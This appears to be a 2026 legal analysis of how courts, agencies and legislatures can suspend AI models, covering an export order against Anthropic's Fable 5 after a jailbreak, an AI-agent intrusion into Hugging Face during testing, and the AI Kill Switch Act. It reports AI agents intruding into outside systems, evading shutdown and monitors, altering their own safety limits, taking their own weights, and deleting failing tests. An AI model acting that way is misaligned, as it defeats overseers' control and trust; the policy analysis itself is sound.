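A private plaintiff can sue under California's unfair competition law only if she has lost money or property because of the practice she challenges. Voters added that requirement in 2004. The four groups claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to address the harms that the companies' models could cause.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging them from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff spent time investigating the policy and advising doctors how to respond. The court held that resources spent this way can count as lost money or property if an organisation spends them to protect a mission it already had. Resources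 spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it don't count.

The groups will therefore need records of what they gave up, and when. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also campaigns on drug prices and trade. If it took staff off one of those campaigns to advise the public about AI agents, that would fit the rule fairly well. The companies could argue that the Alliance for Secure AI has diverted nothing, because warning people about AI is its ordinary work. The case can probably continue if one of the four groups qualifies.

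Federal courts are stricter about who can sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that doctors' groups opposed to abortion couldn't gain standing to challenge the rules on an abortion drug by spending money to oppose those rules. This gave the nonprofits a good reason to sue in state court.

Standing based on diverted resources does not require anyone to have suffered the catastrophe, because the loss is an expense the groups have already paid. But that expense proves only that the groups took the threat seriously. They would need different evidence to prove that the threat justifies a freeze.

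Private groups also can't rely on the presumption of public harm that helps California's government when it enforces its own laws, so they have to prove the balance of harm themselves. The harm on the other side would be large. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The groups would answer that no amount of investment outweighs human extinction, which is true if extinction is likely enough to count.

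### What the lawyers say

Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general who represents the nonprofits, argues that a company plainly breaks the law if it knowingly sells something unsafe "in any respect", according to Common Dreams. Taken literally, that standard would make it illegal to sell cars and kitchen knives. His argument is stronger when he limits it to systems that can escape human control, because he can then point to incidents and ask what the companies have done to prevent another.

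Law360 asked whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster and reported that attorneys' answer was "not so fast". OpenAI's lawyers are contesting even suits over harm that has already happened. In November, they asked a federal court to dismiss separate suits by survivors and families of victims of the Florida State shooting, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). If judges accept that argument where people have already died, plaintiffs who rely on a forecast can expect more difficulty.

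### California's narrower suit

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own case against OpenAI in the same court. He also relies on the unfair competition law and public nuisance, but his case centers on the Hugging Face intrusion. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict control over those tests.

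Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press. Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

Of the cases filed in 2026, Bonta's seems the most likely to produce an order that affects how a developer builds its models. He has a past event to prove, and he can invoke the presumption that the nonprofits lack. The remedy also follows from the violation. If poor isolation and monitoring caused the attack, a judge can order better isolation and monitoring without deciding whether AI will destroy humanity.

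OpenAI will argue that its new safeguards have made another attack unlikely, so the judge would still have to make a prediction, but only about whether a known failure will recur. Bonta also alleges that nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the violations or the future risk, because OpenAI hasn't been open about them. That might justify an order to disclose test records even if the evidence is too weak to justify a stricter order.

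## Can a government agency suspend a model without going to court first?

An agency can restrict a model without first persuading a judge, as Florida and the nonprofits must, if a statute authorizes it. The developer then has to challenge the restriction in court. In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models using export controls, the laws that limit what people may send abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer within five hours of receiving the order, and no court ever decided whether the order was lawful.

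### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added safeguards to stop it from helping with computer intrusion. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Whether Fable 5 was safe to release therefore depended mostly on whether its safeguards worked.

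Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

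The government and the company give different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company would need a licence to give either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

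Under the order's terms, Americans could still use the models. But a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, since an internet address may indicate only which country someone is in. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

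An order that restricted one group of users therefore shut out everyone. A judge who wanted to bar only certain people from a model would also have to ask how the developer could identify them. If the developer needed several weeks to build identity checks, an order that took effect at once would in effect ban everyone from the model until the checks were ready.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

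### What the jailbreak showed

The government has not published its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak by the evening of 12 June. Anthropic had also reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic described the exploit code in a fuller account on 30 June.

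Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but an outside expert also questioned the government's response. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that it seemed "way out of line" with the research. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending computer systems normally need.

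David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, took a much graver view and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). An administration official said other models were not national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests suggest that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous. But the government could reasonably worry about what someone else might get out of it next, because the model behind the safeguards had abilities that its rivals lacked.

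The jailbreak's strength as evidence of that danger depends on what it unlocked. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests, and sets them to block many probably harmless requests too, as a margin for error. The company says Amazon's method got past blocks within that margin but didn't unlock any of the abilities unique to Mythos. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much stronger evidence of danger, but Anthropic says nobody had found one.

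Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, halt nearly all new releases. Suppose, to invent a number, that 5% of new models are truly dangerous, and that testers can find a narrow jailbreak in every model, dangerous or not. Among 1,000 models, the testers would find jailbreaks in all 50 dangerous ones and all 950 others. The chance that a model with a jailbreak is dangerous would then be

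50 / (50 + 950) = 5%,

exactly what it was before the testing. The finding tells the government something only if dangerous models are easier to jailbreak, or if the details are worse than usual. Amazon's researchers needed only two days after the release, which might count as such a detail. Against that, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards beforehand without finding a universal jailbreak.

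The English rule on proving past events would not have helped Anthropic, because the company accepted that the jailbreak had happened and disputed only how much danger it implied.

### What Commerce had to show

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had often used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that something will reach military-intelligence users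 in certain countries, including China and Russia.

A finding of "unacceptable risk" is a prediction of danger, but the phrase doesn't specify how likely or imminent the harm must be. Commerce didn't have to persuade anyone outside the government before it acted. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026) what evidentiary threshold he had applied, what facts supported the finding and what would make him lift the order.

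Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified at a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law didn't require them to.

Kessler said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. But they may have reached that view only after the order, and Anthropic's announcement includes no confirmation from the center.

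Using a hosted model also probably doesn't count as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members didn't think existing law covered it.

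Commerce could reply that foreign rivals copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The export restriction on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country already excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

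Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the government's authority plausible because some of Fable 5's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone develop tools for cyberattacks. But he thought this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, so the legal argument depended on the disputed facts. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

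The order was also much broader than the danger it cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. Lutnick didn't explain why, though an agency might argue that a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a Canadian.

### Why no court reviewed the order

Anthropic didn't challenge the directive in court, but one of its customers did. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, describing its loss of Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case after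 the government lifted the controls.

It would have had difficulty winning even if the order had lasted. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge reviewing a federal agency's decision usually asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, rather than deciding the facts afresh. Some statutes require "substantial evidence", which is less than a preponderance. In *Consolo v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an agency's finding can stand even if the evidence would also support the opposite conclusion.

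Evidence that is too weak to win a lawsuit can be enough to uphold an agency's finding. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is as dangerous as the government claims. If the attorney general had to prove the danger by a preponderance of the evidence, the judge would refuse to suspend the model. If an agency had already found the model that dangerous, the judge might have to uphold the finding, because a reasonable official could have disagreed with her.

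Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to decide that for themselves. A developer's best argument might therefore be that remote access is not an export, since a judge could accept it without any knowledge of jailbreaks.

But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency plainly went beyond its powers, but the second claim is difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged being put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command,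 not just made an ordinary legal mistake. An arguable reading of "export" by Commerce might survive that test even if a judge thought it was wrong.

Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision, but it complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the nineteen days its models were offline, and the company needed the goodwill of the department that could end the order.

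### Who had to prove what to end it

After Lutnick sent the letter, Anthropic in practice carried the burden of proof. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, though many experts say no developer knows how to build them. The company instead trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, and the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

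Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" and to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He didn't say what standard Anthropic had met, so other developers can't learn from the letter how to meet it.

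A gun owner has more protection under Colorado's red-flag law than Anthropic had under Lutnick's order. The Colorado law requires sworn facts, a judge's finding and a full hearing within two weeks. Lutnick didn't have to disclose any facts, his order had no end date, and Anthropic had to make its case to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

There are good reasons to let an agency act this quickly. If a model could help attackers break into a bank tonight, a hearing in two weeks is too late. Some of the evidence may be secret. A mistaken suspension also does less lasting damage than mistakenly destroying a product, because the developer can switch a hosted model back on. But these reasons don't justify denying the company a written explanation within a few days and a decision from someone independent soon afterwards.

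Anthropic doesn't object to the power itself. In its statement on the directive, it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a way to score jailbreaks by:

- how much they add to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack they help with;
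- how easily someone could turn them into a real attack;
- how easily others could find them.

A scale like this would give an agency something definite to prove. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first test and fairly low on the second. But the companies drafting the scale sell AI models or invest in companies that do. Somebody else would have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

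The directive also affected companies that did not receive it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A June executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. A developer that fears a letter like Lutnick's may delay a model even if no official has found it dangerous.

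### The Pentagon's finding against Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had already acted against Anthropic for a different reason. It wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business.

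The designation stopped the military from using Anthropic's models and barred contractors from using them on defence work, but it left the models on the public market. Under the statutes, a supply-chain risk is broadly a risk that someone will sabotage or tamper with a product the government relies on, so Hegseth's finding was partly a forecast of how Anthropic would behave as a supplier.

He relied on two statutes, so two courts reviewed the dispute. According to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal trial court in California was considering a designation under a military procurement statute, while the appeals court was reviewing a separate designation under a law on government purchasing generally.

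In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), she found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The department kept negotiating for a contract right after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also ruled that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to some process before the government acted.

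Anthropic had to prove unlawful retaliation, not that its models were safe. Lin found nothing to support the government's forecast, so she didn't have to choose between two plausible ones. Her reasoning would be harder to apply to the Fable 5 directive because officials could cite at least one real jailbreak, even if they disliked Anthropic.

The Washington case went differently. The purchasing statute requires the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies acting first. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the supplier can then petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The judges can set a designation aside if it is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record, but they don't make their own finding about the supplier.

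In April, three judges refused to suspend the second designation while they reviewed whether it was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported, and gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict.

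At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and could have just stopped buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In late September, a divided panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The ruling left the second designation in place, even though Lin had rejected the first. The government was expected to contest her decision.

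The Pentagon's victory offers only limited support for an agency's power to suspend a model. Judges have long given the government wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, particularly for the military, but an agency that stops the public from using a model isn't choosing a supplier. The April ruling is still a warning to developers, because the judges treated a leading AI company's losses as minor when weighed against the government's security interest.

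### The European Commission's route

The European Union's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, restrict general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning broadly that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

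The process can start when a panel of independent scientists sends the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, and it must give its facts and reasons. If Amazon's report had reached these scientists, they would have had to explain in writing why it suggested a danger to Europe in order to send an alert.

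Article 91 then lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, which the Act calls the provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to it, including its source code. The provider must cooperate, so it carries a burden of production. This addresses the problem in the water-utility case, where the developer holds most of the test logs.

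Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a provider reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also request that the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on reducing risks. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Under a literal reading, the Commission would need stronger grounds to ask for a better filter than to ask for the model's withdrawal. A court would probably avoid that result, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a recall should need at least as much justification as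 a milder measure. But a provider could still use the wording to dispute what the Commission has to show.

"Substantiated" at least rules out bare suspicion. The EU courts have taken a similar approach to other products. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban on using one of its antibiotics in animal feed. Officials feared that this use would make human infections harder to treat. The court upheld the ban, though scientists disagreed about the danger. It held that officials may act before a risk is fully proved but may not rely on a purely hypothetical one. If the same approach applied to AI, the Commission would have to produce solid evidence of danger but would not have to show that a disaster was more likely than not.

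The provider normally has a right to be heard before the Commission acts. The AI Act takes this right from EU product safety rules, which allow at least ten working days for a response. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible and then promptly review its decision. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" and accept the provider's promises instead. The Commission can make those promises binding, so a bargain like Anthropic's would be published in legal form.

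In the water-utility case, the release is three weeks away, and ten working days would take up two of those weeks. That would leave the Commission one week to gather documents, test the model and reach a decision, so it would probably have to call the matter urgent.

A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. Like an American court reviewing an agency's decision, the General Court reviews the Commission's reasons instead of making its own forecast. The Commission has the initial burden of justifying a restriction, but the provider has to sue and show what was wrong with the decision.

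The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. As of mid-November, the Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under Article 93, so nobody yet knows how much evidence it would require to do so.

### How California stopped Cruise's driverless cars

An American regulator stopped a piece of AI software in 2023. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

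On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, effective immediately. State rules allow this when a company's conduct creates an "unreasonable risk" to the public. The department also concluded that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had trouble with a poor internet connection, and that they never mentioned the dragging.

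The department could rely on a past injury, but it still had to predict that the cars would remain dangerous. One crash was better evidence for that prediction than it would have been for a fleet of human drivers, because Cruise's cars ran the same software and might all make the same mistake. In November, the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, though a user's instructions can change how each copy behaves.

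Cruise bore the burden of proof both before and after the suspension. It had to satisfy the state's safety requirements to get its permits, and the department said it would restore them only once Cruise had met the conditions to the department's satisfaction. The suspension had no fixed end, but Cruise could still test its cars in California with a human behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

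The department could act so easily because Cruise needed its permission to be on the road. American developers generally don't need a licence to offer an AI model. Lutnick had to impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release, and this stopped the models because Anthropic didn't yet have one.

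## What would a law written for AI models require, and who would carry the burden?

The Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to restrict Fable 5, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). To give the government a power designed for AI, Lieu, a Democrat from California, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026 together with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a powerful AI system, but only after something had gone wrong. It was still in a House committee on 26 November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

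### Which models and companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer an AI system to others, for instance through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

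The revenue test could exempt a company's newest model. Read literally, it counts only revenue from that model, and a model released in June earned nothing the year before. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 for the rest of 2026, even though Lieu's office cites the model as a reason for the bill. A judge might instead count revenue from all of a company's models. Homeland Security could also settle the question, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

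### What has to go wrong first

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
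- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a system that alters its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the definition isn't limited to them. It could also cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished, since that assistant is arguably pursuing an unintended goal.

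Most of these incidents can occur without anyone being hurt. If a model switches off its monitor, the reason to suspend it is the danger of what it might do next. The bill treats the incident as enough evidence of that danger, much as a domestic-violence statute treats proven past violence as enough to justify protection. The Secretary therefore doesn't have to make a separate prediction before acting. Choosing a remedy still requires some prediction, because the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

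The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the rules about what companies must be able to do, and these rules don't authorise an order. Homeland Security must consider requiring companies to have graduated responses to such a risk, which might include slowing the system down, disabling one capability, suspending the whole system, or moving customers to an earlier version. The emergency clause gives the government less power than Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described when he praised the bill for empowering it to act if a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

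Homeland Security couldn't use the bill to stop the water-utility model, which has done nothing outside a simulation.

The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary to meet in finding that an incident happened, or that it was serious enough to justify a shutdown. The Secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.

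### Would the bill cover the incident that prompted it?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had intruded into Hugging Face. But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and OpenAI said the intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. One of the models was also unreleased, but the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

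The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Homeland Security could argue that agents inside another company's computers have left any environment their developer controls. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running.

There is a good reason to exclude tests. Testers deliberately try to provoke a model into hiding its abilities, and a developer that risked a shutdown order every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. This doesn't justify excluding damage to outsiders, so Congress could limit the exclusion to conduct whose effects stay within the test environment.

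The Fable 5 jailbreak isn't clearly a loss of control under the bill either. Amazon's researchers asked for exploit code and the model supplied it, so the model wasn't resisting anyone's control. The government could argue that Anthropic never intended the model to help with exploits, but on that reading nearly every successful jailbreak would be a loss of control.

### What a company could do about an order

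A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no response counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

The judges would probably review the order as deferentially as they review other agency decisions, since the bill doesn't set a different standard of review. Unlike the export-control statute, the bill doesn't exempt these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could therefore dispute the meaning of "structured testing" without showing that the Secretary plainly exceeded the law.

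The order has no end date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting it once the company has repaired the model. The company must request reconsideration within two days, which is too soon for most repairs. In practice, it would have to negotiate with Homeland Security, as Anthropic did with Commerce.

Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It must offer a hearing before imposing either fine, but it doesn't have to offer one before shutting down the product, which could cost the company far more.

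### The objections and the sponsors' case

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, objected to the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power to stop a cyber intrusion quickly, and much more likely to misuse it. He fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official requirements and stop competing to do better. He expects the bill to put American companies at a disadvantage because American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and he believes strict rules did the same to American drone makers. He also raised free-speech concerns.

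The bill's deadlines partly support his doubt about speed. Companies have 15 days to report a covered incident, and by then a rogue system may have done most of its damage. The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss. An official who wanted to punish a company would have to point to an incident, but the definition of an incident is very broad, and the order would have no end date.

The sponsors argue that nothing requires a developer to be able to stop its own system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compared shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu has described the bill as a targeted measure that wouldn't dictate how companies build models, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86%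 of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

Most of these arguments support the duty to have an off switch, while Thierer's fear of misuse concerns the power to make a company use it. Congress could pass the duty alone, or pass both and attach a standard of proof and an expiry date to the power. If the bill fails this year, it could return in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post.

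### How the states retreated from predicted danger

Two state legislatures have passed bills that would have let a court stop a model because of what it might do. Neither prohibition survived.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued for an injunction under the act, which would have given her the statute she now lacks in the water-utility case.

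SB 1047 set no special standard of proof for that lawsuit, so the attorney general would presumably have needed a preponderance of the evidence. The state would have had to prove only an unreasonable risk of the disaster, and the bill didn't attach a number to "unreasonable". It did list evidence relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety plan and how it compared with similar developers' plans.

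The developer would have had to produce much of the evidence. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could have demanded its full safety plan and the annual report of an independent auditor. The developer would also have had to maintain the ability to shut down the model and any training, and describe in advance when it would do so.

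Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law-review note. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. The note cites a forecast that the price of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, which would have let powerful models drop below the cost threshold. Regulators could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the cost threshold. The Kill Switch Act also initially sets a $100 million threshold, but it lets Homeland Security revise the definition.

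New York's legislature tried a similar prohibition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

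The bill also provided that when an attacker came between the model and the victim, the attacker's crime would count against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the crime was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. In the water-utility case, the attorney general would have to argue these three points about a hypothetical future attacker.

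Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's newer law and take effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists developers' duties to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it lists no ban on deploying a dangerous model. Penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million.

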